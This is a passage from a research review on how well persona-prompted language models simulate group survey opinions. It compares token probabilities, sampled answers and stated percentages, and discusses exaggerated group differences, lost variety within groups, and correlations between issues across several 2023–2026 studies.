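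Steering moves the model in the right direction for each group, and B gains a good deal. Whether to use the persona prompt depends on the group, so a study should publish each group's score with and without it.

### Early results on voters and countries

The best-known favourable result, from Argyle and colleagues (2023), is older than OpinionQA's. They gave GPT-3 detailed backstories of Americans and called the resulting sets of answers "silicon samples". According to *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026), these samples came close to the answers of real subgroups for some survey instruments and some groups. Argyle and colleagues called this property algorithmic fidelity.

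The result is compatible with OpinionQA's. Santurkar and colleagues point out that Argyle and colleagues examined voting patterns and word associations, a much narrower range than the topics in the Pew polls. A backstory that includes a person's party predicts their vote for president well, but it is much less useful for predicting whether they trust nutrition scientists or would feel comfortable with a driverless car. A model can therefore do well on votes and poorly on a broad survey.

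Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with nationally representative surveys and found that the models' default answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They then added a national identity to the prompt, a method known as cultural prompting. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that, with the later GPT versions, this improved the match with survey answers for 71 to 81 percent of countries but didn't eliminate the Western default.

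This is evidence that a short prompt can help many groups at once, but the match did not improve for a fifth to nearly a third of countries. The share of countries with a better match also doesn't show how much better it was. Tao and colleagues set the models to give the same answer every time, which is a reasonable way to find a country's typical position but can't reproduce the disagreement among its people.

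### Tests with a matched default

Taday Morocho and colleagues designed a more direct comparison, using 2,596 American respondents and 31 questions from the World Values Survey. Two small open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, answered each question for each respondent. In one condition, the prompt described the respondent by up to eight traits: gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. The other condition omitted the description and kept everything else the same. Each model produced more than 70,000 usable respondent-question pairs.

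They scored the answers by "hard similarity", the share that exactly matched the respondent's own, and by "soft similarity", which also gives partial credit for close answers on the 22 questions with ordered options.

| | Hard, no persona | Hard, persona | Soft, no persona | Soft, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.621 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.391 | 0.398 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
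| Random guesses | 0.273 | – | 0.537 | – |

Both models beat random guessing, but giving them eight facts about each respondent did almost nothing to improve the match with that person's answers. Taday Morocho and colleagues write in their abstract that persona prompts significantly worsened the match in many cases. However, their overall results show no statistically significant difference in either direction, so it is safer to conclude that the prompts brought no clear gain.

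Results for some questions and groups changed more than the averages. A few questions accounted for most of the change, including one about confidence in the United Nations, where the persona increased exact matches for both models. Among groups, the largest changes tended to be in those with few respondents. With Llama-2-13B, for example, exact matches for people who had never had a job fell from 39 to 31 percent.

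The income groups are larger and show a mild form of the pattern in the invented example. With Llama-2-13B, the persona raised exact matches for low-income respondents from 34.7 to 36.6 percent and lowered them for medium-income respondents from 37.9 to 36.7 percent. The gap shrank from 3.2 points to 0.1, and more than a third of that came from the medium-income group's loss. Neither change was statistically significant, so these results only illustrate the pattern.

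The study tested only two models, one of them from 2023, with a single wording of the prompt. Each model answered each question once per respondent, so the results don't show how much the answers would vary between runs. Much larger models might make better use of the same eight facts.

*Reward Model Perspectives* also compared steered answers with a default, using OpinionQA's three types of prompt on reward models. The study converted the scores these models gave to the answer options into a distribution. Most models matched the groups better without steering than with it.

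The study's account of the effect size is confusing. It reports almost no statistically significant effects of steering, but also gives significant results for all three types of prompt, with small effect sizes of 0.086 for biographies, 0.148 for pretending and 0.064 for survey answers. Steering probably changed the scores detectably but only slightly, and did not reliably improve them.

This is weak evidence about chat models, because developers train reward models to grade responses, not to play roles. It could still matter for how chat models develop. If a reward model's scores depend little on the group named in the prompt, training a language model on those scores does little to reward it for representing that group faithfully.

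### Why individuals are harder to predict than groups

Persona prompts may also fail to predict people's answers because the traits in them don't determine those answers. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, Hu and Collier (2024) found that traits such as gender, age and education explained under 10 percent of the variation in people's judgements of text for most subjective tasks. These were annotation tasks, not opinion polls, so the figure may not apply exactly to polls. Even a model that knew exactly how traits relate to answers would be wrong about many individuals.

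The invented example shows why this matters less for groups. If the options are numbered from 1 to 4, the average answer is 2 in group A and 3 in group B, and the variance within each group is 1. If the groups are equally large, the difference between their averages adds 0.25 to the total variance, so group membership explains 0.25 out of 1.25, or 20 percent. Knowing somebody's group raises the chance of guessing their answer correctly from 25 percent to only 40 percent. A model can still reproduce both group distributions perfectly, because that requires only the share of each group that chose each option, not which person chose it.

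A test on individuals can even reward the wrong behaviour. Compare two ways to simulate the members of group A:

| | Exact matches with individuals | Alignment score with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Draw each answer from the group's real distribution | 30% | 1.00 |
| Choose option 1 for everyone | 40% | 0.67 |

The first row's 30 percent is the chance that two independent draws agree, or 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1². A simulator that represents the group perfectly therefore scores lower on exact matches than one that gives every member the most common answer. The scores in Taday Morocho and colleagues have the same limitation. They show that the two models could not use a person's traits to predict that person's answers, but not whether the simulated groups had the right distributions.

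The example shows that Hu and Collier's figure is not a ceiling on how well demographic prompts can match distributions, though Czolgowski and Iyasele treat it as one for distributions too. A weaker version of their point is true. When a trait explains little of the variation, the groups it defines give similar answers, so a default that matches the whole population is already close to each group and steering can add little. In the example, even perfect steering could gain only 0.17 over a default of 25 percent for each option. This can't explain the poor steered scores in OpinionQA, because those models' defaults were far from the population's answers.

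### Unequal steering towards left and right

Several studies report that models move further when steered towards the political right than towards the left. The simplest explanation is that they start left of centre. Suppose an economic scale runs from 0 at the right, or free-market, end to 100 at the left end, and a model's default is 65. If the model follows both steering instructions perfectly, it still moves 65 points to reach the right end but only 35 to reach the left.

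*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models' answers moved separately from how close they came to the target. In May 2026, seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4.3, took a 70-question political test. Each model took it ten times without a persona and ten times under each of 12 political personas, giving 63,700 answers in total. The personas, each a paragraph in the system prompt, ranged from moderate to extreme. The figures below are averages for the extreme personas, in points on scales from 0 to 100. The movement figure combines an economic axis and a social axis that runs from progress to tradition.

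| Persona | Distance moved from default | Remaining distance to target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Social libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

On economics, the models moved further when asked to answer as right-wing, but ended closer to the target when asked to answer as left-wing. Six of the seven started in the left-progressive quadrant, so the left-wing target was nearer. Models would therefore seem better at following right-wing instructions if a study measured only movement, and better at following left-wing ones if it measured only closeness to the target.

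The models' starting point doesn't fully explain why the authoritarian persona moved them further than the libertarian one. On a separate axis for views of government, where 0 stands for authority and 100 for liberty, the models started at about 56. The authoritarian persona moved them down by 49.9 points, about 89 percent of the available distance, and the libertarian persona moved them up by 29.3 points, about 67 percent. Bućan and colleagues rightly emphasise that the models complied with both personas, but they complied more fully with the authoritarian one and finished closer to its end of the axis.

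More forceful wording did not always move answers further in the intended direction. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers on economics under the most radical left persona than under the milder version. Neutral answers do not explain this, since the models chose the neutral option only 1.9 percent of the time under the radical persona, compared with 37.9 percent by default.

Steering can move smaller open models in the wrong direction. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* added the label "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" to 200,000 invented personas and had seven models take the Political Compass Test as each persona. The shifts below are relative to the same personas without a label, and positive numbers mean further right or more authoritarian.

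| Model | Economic, left-libertarian label | Economic, right-authoritarian label | Social, left-libertarian label | Social, right-authoritarian label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.83 | +1.59 | −0.40 | +1.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.74 | +4.52 | −0.95 | +3.71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.02 | +4.67 | −1.90 | +7.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.77 | +5.55 | −2.35 | +6.88 |

The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models as intended. The left-libertarian label moved three of the four small models to the right on economics, and it moved Qwen2.5-7B further right than the right-authoritarian label did. A left-leaning default could explain a small shift to the left, but not one to the right. Small models may react more to the word "libertarian", which in American usage often refers to support for free markets, than to "left". All the models with 70 billion parameters or more moved as intended.

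Neither study compared the steered answers with those of real people, so neither shows how well a model can represent conservatives or progressives. Bućan and colleagues also described the personas' beliefs in detailed sentences beginning "You believe". Their models only had to apply those views, whereas a prompt that only names Republicans leaves the model to supply what Republicans think. That helps explain how current models can move 50 points on a political test while persona prompts add so little in comparisons with survey respondents. The ends of a political scale also represent groups poorly. In the invented example, a model that put all its probability on option 4 would reach the end of the scale but score 0.67 with group B.

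## What the model knows about a group and what it answers as a member

Describing a group's answers and producing them are different tasks, so a model may be able to do one but not the other. To find out how group B in the invented example would answer, a researcher could ask a model to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option. The researcher could also repeatedly tell the model to answer as a member of group B and count the answers. A model that represented the group perfectly would give 10/20/30/40 with both methods. Real models often give two very different distributions, and the estimate is usually closer to the survey results.

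In this research, a model "knows" a group's opinions if it can state roughly what percentage of the group gives each answer. This is a stricter standard than recognizing which of several answers expresses a stated viewpoint.

### Three readouts and a biased coin

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three ways of getting a distribution of answers from a model. The first uses the token probabilities of the answer letters, as in OpinionQA. The second uses a sequence: the researcher prompts the model for 30 answers in a single response and counts the letters. If 12 of the 30 are D, option D gets 40 percent. The third uses stated percentages: the researcher prompts the model for the distribution in a fixed format and copies the numbers.

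A test with a biased coin compares the readouts without requiring any knowledge about people. The prompt gave GPT-4 the coin's probability of landing heads and an instruction to simulate a flip. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the token for heads should have a probability of 70 percent. GPT-4's token probabilities were far from the figures in the prompt, but its sequences of 30 flips and stated percentages were much closer. Because the prompt contained the right answer, ignorance can't explain the error in the token probabilities.

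The sequence has an advantage over a single flip because the model continues text that includes the earlier flips. Meister and colleagues found that the probability of heads changed from one position in the sequence to the next, so the 30 flips were not independent draws. If researchers instead send the same prompt 30 separate times, each request starts without the earlier flips, so at the standard settings the counts only estimate the token probabilities. Studies that report "repeated samples" need to specify which procedure they used.

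Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show that a model's answers to separate requests can differ greatly from the distribution it was asked to follow. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent, and it chose A every time. When they swapped the two figures, it chose B every time. The instruction had an effect, but the model treated the likelier option as the correct answer. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 percent of requests. Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also gave certain numbers disproportionately often.

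Across five target distributions, GPT-4o's separate answers had an average total variation distance of 0.52 from the target, where 0 is a perfect match. When the model listed 20 answers in one response or stated the probabilities, the distance fell to 0.03. Raising the temperature, which flattens the token probabilities before the software draws an answer, would not have fixed the mismatch in the separate answers. Jang and colleagues calculate that recovering a 70/30 split could take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's software allows at most 2.

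### The 2024 benchmark

Meister and colleagues then tested the readouts on opinions, using three sets of questions. The first had 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, with answers from six groups: Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black Americans and white Americans. The second had 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national survey questions, chosen because countries disagreed on them most. For the third, they asked 346 people how likely they were to read books from a set of 235, after showing them a summary of each. Book preferences are less directly connected to politics than the survey questions are.

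The table gives the average total variation from the groups' real answers. Lower is better, unlike with the alignment score. The averages combine results from persona prompting and few-shot steering, which adds examples of the group's real answers to the prompt.

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
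| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic's Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Anthropic's software did not provide token probabilities. Guessing the same percentage for every option scored 0.363. Every model beat that score when it stated percentages, but none did when the researchers used token probabilities. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with stated percentages and worse with token probabilities.

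These models are now old, but the result affects how to read earlier work. OpinionQA calculated its steerability scores from token probabilities, and Meister and colleagues argue that such scores underestimate how well models can represent groups. They are right if "represent" means "describe", but the token probabilities still correctly show how a model would answer a multiple-choice question when told to be a member of the group.

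Some of the error in the token probabilities came from putting too much probability on one or two options. The researchers flattened the probabilities using whichever temperature brought them closest to the real survey answers. This lowered GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama's only from 0.495 to 0.469. Choosing the best temperature also requires already having those survey answers.

Crowd workers did the same task for the OpinionQA and book questions, and their estimates of each group's percentages were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages and 0.259 for GPT-3.5's. Meister and colleagues do not consider this a great success for the models, because people are poor judges of what their political opponents think, and it would be odd to base a survey on guesses. The difference in crowd workers' accuracy between their own group and another group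 was not statistically significant. The human floor is a separate measure that compares two samples of people answering for themselves.

The book questions leave little room to measure how well a model can predict a group's tastes, because even a perfect prediction would be off by about 0.15, while a uniform guess was off by 0.223. Only about 18 people from each group rated each book, so the distributions used as the group's real answers are rough. Thirty random draws from a group's distribution miss it by 0.115 on average, and 18 draws would miss it by about 0.15.

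Persona prompts helped a lot with political questions but not with books. On OpinionQA, naming the group lowered the error of Opus's stated percentages from 0.452 to 0.238, but on the books it raised the error from 0.210 to 0.285. Averaged over the five models, a simulated Democrat had a 25 percent chance of being "very likely" to read a book, compared with 12 percent among the Democrats in the study. A model that describes a group's politics well may therefore describe its other preferences poorly.

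### The knowledge-to-simulation gap

Meister and colleagues call the shortfall between describing and producing the knowledge-to-simulation gap and define it as:

**gap = (total variation of the sequence ÷ total variation of the stated percentages) − 1**

The gap ranged from 9.17 percent for GPT-3.5 to 43.63 percent for Opus, with GPT-4 at 21.35 percent. A small gap is not necessarily good. GPT-3.5 had the smallest partly because its stated percentages were the least accurate, which left less room for its sequences to be less accurate still.

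Thirty letters also can't reproduce a distribution exactly, even if the model draws them perfectly. If this sampling error is independent of the error in the stated percentages, and the two combine as standard deviations do, perfect draws from Opus's stated percentages would raise its error from 0.226 to roughly 0.25, a gap of 12 percent. The same calculation gives about 8 percent for GPT-3.5, which is nearly all of its measured gap, but Opus's measured gap is too large for sampling error alone to explain.

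The formula compares stated percentages with sequences. If it used token probabilities instead of sequences, GPT-4's gap would be 140 percent, so the size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as simulation.

Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o estimated the American public's opinions much more accurately when asked for them directly than when it answered as individual personas, the method that survey simulations commonly use. They asked it each of 100 OpinionQA questions 100 times, each time with a different persona described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers had a total variation of 0.46 from the public's. A single request for the public's percentages, without personas, had an error of 0.22. Personas copied from the people who had answered each question did no better, at 0.48, so unrepresentative personas were not the cause of the larger error.

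GPT-4o also answered 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each. In 57 of them it gave the same answer every time, and in 80 it gave one answer more than 90 percent of the time. A real person asked twice will often answer the same way, but a persona with six traits stands for many people who disagree with each other, and the simulation gives all of them one opinion.

Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its stated percentages were more accurate than the personas (0.34 against 0.49, where lower is better).

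In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open-weight models, using 32 million simulated responses to political surveys in the United States and Germany. They described each respondent to the model and averaged the results within groups. Asking the model to state percentages for each simulated person was among the best methods for matching group results, while having it choose a single option worked best for predicting individuals' answers. Letting models reason at length before answering did not consistently help. For the 2016 US presidential vote, stated percentages had no statistically significant advantage over token probabilities.

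Models could have memorised public survey results, but that is unlikely to fully explain why they can state accurate percentages. One survey that Ahnert and colleagues used asked about the 2025 German election, and most of the models' training data dated from before the survey. Stated percentages were still clearly more accurate than token probabilities on that survey.

The gap depends on training. Jang and colleagues asked OLMo-2 models for separate answers and measured how far the distribution of those answers was from the one requested. The error was 0.24 for the base model and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three stages of post-training. Further training on code did not raise the error of another base model. Base models also made substantial errors, so post-training worsened an existing weakness. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models are closer to people when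 they state a distribution than when researchers sample from them, but that the opposite tends to be true of models specialised in human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when stating percentages.

### Disagreement about the likeliest answer

Liu and colleagues tested whether the option with the highest stated percentage is also the one with the highest token probability. They call the stated percentages the knowledge distribution and the token probabilities the behaviour distribution, because the token probabilities determine the answer a model gives. They prompted three models to answer as a typical respondent from each of the 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey.

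| Model | Alignment score, token probabilities | Alignment score, stated percentages | Questions with the same likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.765 | 0.875 | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.804 | 0.865 | 62.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.779 | 0.843 | 60.5% |

The stated percentages score higher for every model, but on about 37 percent of questions their top option differs from the one the model would choose when answering as a member of the group. For example, a model might state that most people in a country consider something "rather important" but answer "very important" as a member of that country.

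The stated percentages were not much better than the token probabilities at identifying each country's most common answer. With partial credit for choosing a nearby option, the stated percentages scored 0.765 to 0.809 and the token probabilities 0.748 to 0.813. The two differed mainly in how widely they spread the answers. On a scale from 0, where everyone chooses one option, to 1, where all options are equally popular, people's answers averaged 0.77. Without a persona, the stated percentages averaged between 0.83 and 0.87 and the token probabilities between 0.17 and 0.51. The token probabilities are therefore much too concentrated, and the stated percentages are slightly too even, which can help a score, as it did with Mongolia.

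The 37 percent also includes near ties. If a model states 31 percent for one option and 30 percent for the next, a tiny change would reverse their order, and near ties like this will be common in distributions this even. Token probabilities are unstable for a different reason. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options and replaced their text with letters, then measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Among their largest models, agreement was 0.27 for ordinary token probabilities and 0.60 for stated percentages. Some disagreements between a model's "knowledge" and its "behaviour" may therefore come from the question's format.

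Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions:

**mixture = w × token probabilities + (1 − w) × stated percentages**

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is fit separately for each model and dataset. The fit keeps the mixture close to the stated percentages but penalises it when its top option differs from the model's own most likely answer. Across six models and the three datasets of the 2024 benchmark, the stated percentages had the same top option as the model's own answer on 71.6 percent of questions, and the mixture did on 95.6 percent. The mixture was also further from people's answers, with total variation rising from 0.288 to 0.338.

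The mixture agrees more with the model's behaviour but describes the group less accurately. Liu and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight, but the error rises by about 17 percent. They score the result by subtracting the total variation from the agreement rate, which gives a percentage point of each equal weight, and they choose the penalty strength that maximises this score. The mixture may be a useful summary of a model, but the stated percentages are better for someone who only wants to estimate a group's opinions.

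### Choosing a readout for an audit

Suppose a model's estimate of the answers in group B is 15/20/30/35, and the real distribution is 10/20/30/40. The running totals differ by 5 points at each of the three steps, so the distance is 0.15 and the alignment score is 0.95. When the same model is told to answer as a member of group B, its token probabilities are 0/0/10/90 and its score is 0.70. Option 4 has the largest share in both results, but the simulated group includes nobody who chose the first two options, which 30 percent of the real group chose.

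The table also includes results for a prompt that names no group. The token probabilities there are the same as in the earlier default, and the stated percentages are an even split, which is correct for a population made up equally of groups A and B.

| Readout | Score with B, no group named | Score with B, group named | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Stated percentages | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

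An auditor who compared the default token probabilities with the steered percentages would report a gain of 0.48, but naming the group never improves the score by more than 0.23. The default and steered answers should therefore always come from the same readout.

In the 2024 benchmark, steering GPT-4 with a persona that named the group lowered its error on OpinionQA, measured as average total variation, from 0.714 to 0.507 with token probabilities and from 0.400 to 0.181 with stated percentages. These improvements are almost equal, at 0.21 and 0.22. Comparing the default token probabilities with the steered percentages would give an improvement of 0.53, but about 60 percent of that would come from changing the readout. A uniform guess scored 0.381, so the steered model did much better than a uniform guess with stated percentages and much worse with token probabilities.

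The best readout for both conditions depends on the purpose. Stated percentages are better for estimating a group's opinion, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses them for this reason, citing the 2024 benchmark. The percentages still need to be checked against a survey of that group or a similar group. Jang and colleagues warn that estimates for a population nobody has surveyed cannot be verified in advance.

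Stated percentages are less suitable for measuring a model's default answers. When the prompt names no group, they estimate the views of people in general, and that estimate may be accurate even if the model always gives a liberal answer when a user asks for its view. An audit of what users receive should use token probabilities or separate answers, or free text if that is how people use the model. It can then add a steered condition in the same format and report the stated percentages as a separate pair.

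For simulated people, the auditor should test the procedure that the simulation will use. If the simulation sends one request per person, a model's accuracy in stating a group's percentages is no evidence that the simulated group will have the right mix of opinions. Jang and colleagues suggest varying the requests by shuffling the options, rephrasing the question and changing where the persona description appears. This reduced the error of their personas from 0.46 to 0.36. Almost any added variety would reduce the error when answers are so concentrated, but the correlation between the simulated and real differences between Democrats and Republicans also rose, from 0.57 to 0.68.

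Meister and colleagues suggest having the model state the percentages and leaving the random draws to an ordinary program. For group B, the program would give about 15 of every 100 simulated people the first option, 20 the second, and so on, preserving the accuracy of the stated percentages. But percentages for separate questions do not show which answers go together. If the program draws each answer independently, a simulated person may strongly support gun control on one question and strongly oppose it on the next.

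## Checking for exaggerated differences and lost variety

A high alignment score means that a simulated group's answers are close to the real ones, but it doesn't show what kind of error remains. A simulation caricatures groups if it makes the differences between them larger than they are among real people, and blurs them if it makes those differences smaller. It flattens a group if the simulated members vary less than the real ones. Flattening can occur alongside either caricature or blurring.

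### Different errors with the same score

In the invented example, group A's real answers are 40/30/20/10 and group B's are 10/20/30/40. The table shows three ways to simulate them. Group B's simulated answers always mirror group A's, so both groups get the same score.

| | Group A's answers | Difference between the groups' averages | Variance within each group | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
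| Real people | 40/30/20/10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Caricature | 55/25/10/10 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Blurring | 32.5/27.5/22.5/17.5 | 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| Flattening | 27.5/47.5/22.5/2.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The scores are equal because each simulation moves group A's running totals by a total of 25 points. A pollster who relied on the caricature would overstate the disagreement between the groups by half, and one who relied on the blurred version would miss half of it. The flattened version reproduces the difference between the averages exactly, but it shrinks the share of group A that chose option 4 from 10 percent to 2.5 percent.

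In OpinionQA, OpenAI's models scored roughly 0.73 to 0.88 when steered, below 0.92, so their distortions could be larger than these.

### Splitting the variance

Statisticians split the variance of a population's answers into a part within groups and a part between them:

**total variance = Σ w·v + Σ w·(m − M)²**

Each sum runs over the groups. For each group, w is its share of the population, v is the variance of its members' answers, and m is their average answer. M is the average answer for the whole population. The first sum is the variance within groups, and the second is the variance between them. The share of the variance that group membership explains, written η² (eta squared), is the second sum divided by the total variance.

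In the invented example, group membership explains 20 percent of the variance in real people's answers but about 96 percent of the variance in simulated answers. The persona prompts tried earlier produced 90/10/0/0 for group A and 0/0/10/90 for group B. Those answers average 1.1 and 3.9, and the variance within each group is only 0.09. The variance between the groups is 1.4², or 1.96, so group membership explains 1.96 of the total variance of 2.05.

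The share reached 96 percent because the variance between the groups grew almost eightfold, from 0.25 to 1.96, which is caricature, and the variance within each group fell by 91 percent, to 0.09, which is flattening. With flattening alone, and the real difference between the averages, group membership would explain 74 percent of the variance.

A high η² therefore doesn't prove caricature. In the table above, η² is 36 percent for the caricature and 5 percent for the blurred version, but it also rises to 29 percent for the flattened version, where the group averages are correct. A study that reports η² should also report the differences between group averages and the variance within groups.

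### Political views and party in simulated surveys

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared simulated answers with real ones on 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each question, they selected about 100 real respondents and gave the model a list of each person's traits, which for Americans were age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. They asked for a single answer from that person in one prompt and a probability for each option in another. They calculated η² for the questions whose answers have a natural order.

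Their "stereotyping index" is η² among the simulated people minus η² among the real ones. One American question is whether it is better for everyone if the man works outside the home and the woman looks after the family. Political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in real people's answers, but 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation among real people and up to 67 percent in the models. Across seven political categories, the share of real Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13 to 24 percent.

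These are extreme cases. When the models gave single answers, the median index ranged across models from 0.03 to 0.08 on the American survey and from 0.03 to 0.14 on the World Values Survey. The American figures are also based on only three questions, because the other seven had no ordered answers. Two of the three are the questions about gender roles and banks.

Sample size is another reason to be cautious about the smaller values. The human figures come from the full surveys, but the models' come from about 100 simulated respondents per question, and small samples inflate η². With seven political groups and 100 respondents, η² averages about 6 percent even when politics has no connection with the answers. This inflation can't explain a figure of 67 percent, but it is as large as many of the median differences.

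Chen and colleagues checked the result with Cramér's V, which measures how strongly group and answer are associated without treating the answers as numbers, so it covers all ten American questions. Sonnet's values exceeded the human ones by a median of 0.15, and the difference was statistically significant for 22 of 40 combinations of question and trait. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on how the researchers numbered the options, but it is much less uniform than the banks example suggests.

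They also measured the differences between groups directly, by comparing the share of each group at the high end of the answer scale. With Sonnet's single answers, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the real gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. On a question about whether people should provide for themselves or the government should provide for them, the gap between education levels was less than 5 percentage points among real people and 74 among Sonnet's simulated people. In half of the American comparisons, the group with the highest share in the simulation did not have the highest share in reality. Small samples also inflate the gap between the highest and lowest groups, but by far less than 70 points.

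How well the models matched the population as a whole did not reveal any of this. Chen and colleagues measured that match with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. When Sonnet gave probabilities, its divergence from the American public was 0.017, close to a perfect match, yet its median stereotyping index was 0.10. More capable models did no better. Sonnet had a higher median index than Haiku on both surveys. When the Llama models gave single answers on the World Values Survey, the larger one had a median index of 0.14 and the smaller one 0.03.

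A second study, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), reports the gap between the parties and the spread within them separately, which lets readers tell caricature from flattening. The researchers described real respondents to a model by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and drew one answer to each question for each person. The respondents came from three American surveys. The first, called CEK, asked 622 people recruited online about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The others were the 2024 General Social Survey (856 people, 12 questions) and HM, a survey on federal spending (1,284 people, five questions).

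The figures below are ratios to the values for real people, so 1 is a perfect result.

| Model and survey | Gap between the parties | Standard deviation within parties | Share of variance that party explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, CEK | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, General Social Survey | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HM | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B, CEK | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
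| Gemma-4-26B, General Social Survey | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma-4-26B, HM | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, CEK | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Bang and colleagues compared two separate samples of real people to get a human floor. The ratio for the share of variation that party explains stayed close to 1, between 1.01 and 1.20.

Every model exaggerated the differences between the parties, but some lost much more of the variety within each party than others. Squaring the first two columns gives roughly the ratio of each model's variance to the human variance. On CEK, Qwen's variance between the parties was about 3.4 times the human value, while its variance within them was still about 83 percent of the human value, so nearly all of its distortion came from exaggerating party differences. Gemma's variance between the parties was similar, at 3.1 times the human value, but its variance within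 them was about 31 percent of the human value. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were five times the human value between the parties and 17 percent within them.

GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every measure, but it was tested differently. It answered all of a person's questions in one response, with low reasoning effort, and only on CEK. The other two models' answers came from token probabilities computed separately for each question. Having earlier answers in context may make a model's later answers more consistent with them. The result shows that being a frontier model isn't enough to avoid the problem, but it doesn't show that larger models are worse.

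### Which opinions go together

Simulated people may combine opinions in unrealistic ways even if the distribution of answers to every question is right for every group. Suppose real people split evenly on each of two yes-or-no questions, and 60 percent of them give the same answer to both, so the correlation between the questions is 0.2. If simulated people also split evenly on each question but 90 percent give the same answer to both, the correlation is 0.8. The alignment score is still a perfect 1, because it is calculated one question at a time.

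Simulated people tend to be too consistent in their views across issues. Bang and colleagues found that correlations between answers on unrelated topics, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as among real people, so the simulated public resembled a population of committed ideologues. They connect this with research on public opinion since the 1960s, which finds that most people form views issue by issue and that ideological consistency is mainly a trait of those who follow politics closely.

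Comparing each party's answers one question at a time can miss exaggerated correlations between topics. In a further test, Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers on CEK until each party's distribution matched a sample of real people on every question, which necessarily removed the exaggerated gap between the parties. The simulations would then look almost perfect in a party-by-party comparison of distributions, but correlations between topics were still 1.21 times the human level for Qwen and 2.03 times for Gemma. The ratio between two samples of real people was about 1.06.

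Variety within a simulated group can also come from the wrong source. Real people differ from each other but mostly repeat their own answers. When CEK's respondents answered the same questions ten days later, they crossed the midpoint of the scale in only 8.1 percent of cases. Two draws from Qwen for the same simulated person agreed much less, with a correlation, after adjustment for party, that was 52 percent of the human level. Qwen's spread within parties looks nearly human in the table above, but much of it comes from random variation between draws. Among real people, the spread comes mostly from lasting differences of opinion. Researchers who measure variety should therefore ask each simulated person the same questions at least twice. Adding randomness to the answers is also an inadequate repair, because it weakens the excessive correlations without giving the simulated people steady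 views.

The comparison of a small model, phi-3, with its fine-tuned OpinionGPT variants in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* looked at correlations from a different angle. The study used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, and drew 500 answers per question for each group. Fine-tuning matched the groups' distributions better than persona prompting for eight of the ten. The researchers then calculated how each pair of questions moved together across the ten groups' average answers, and compared the resulting pattern with the pattern among real people:

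| | Match with the real pattern of correlations |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned variants | 0.090 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 |
| Real averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 |
| Two halves of the real respondents | 0.999 |

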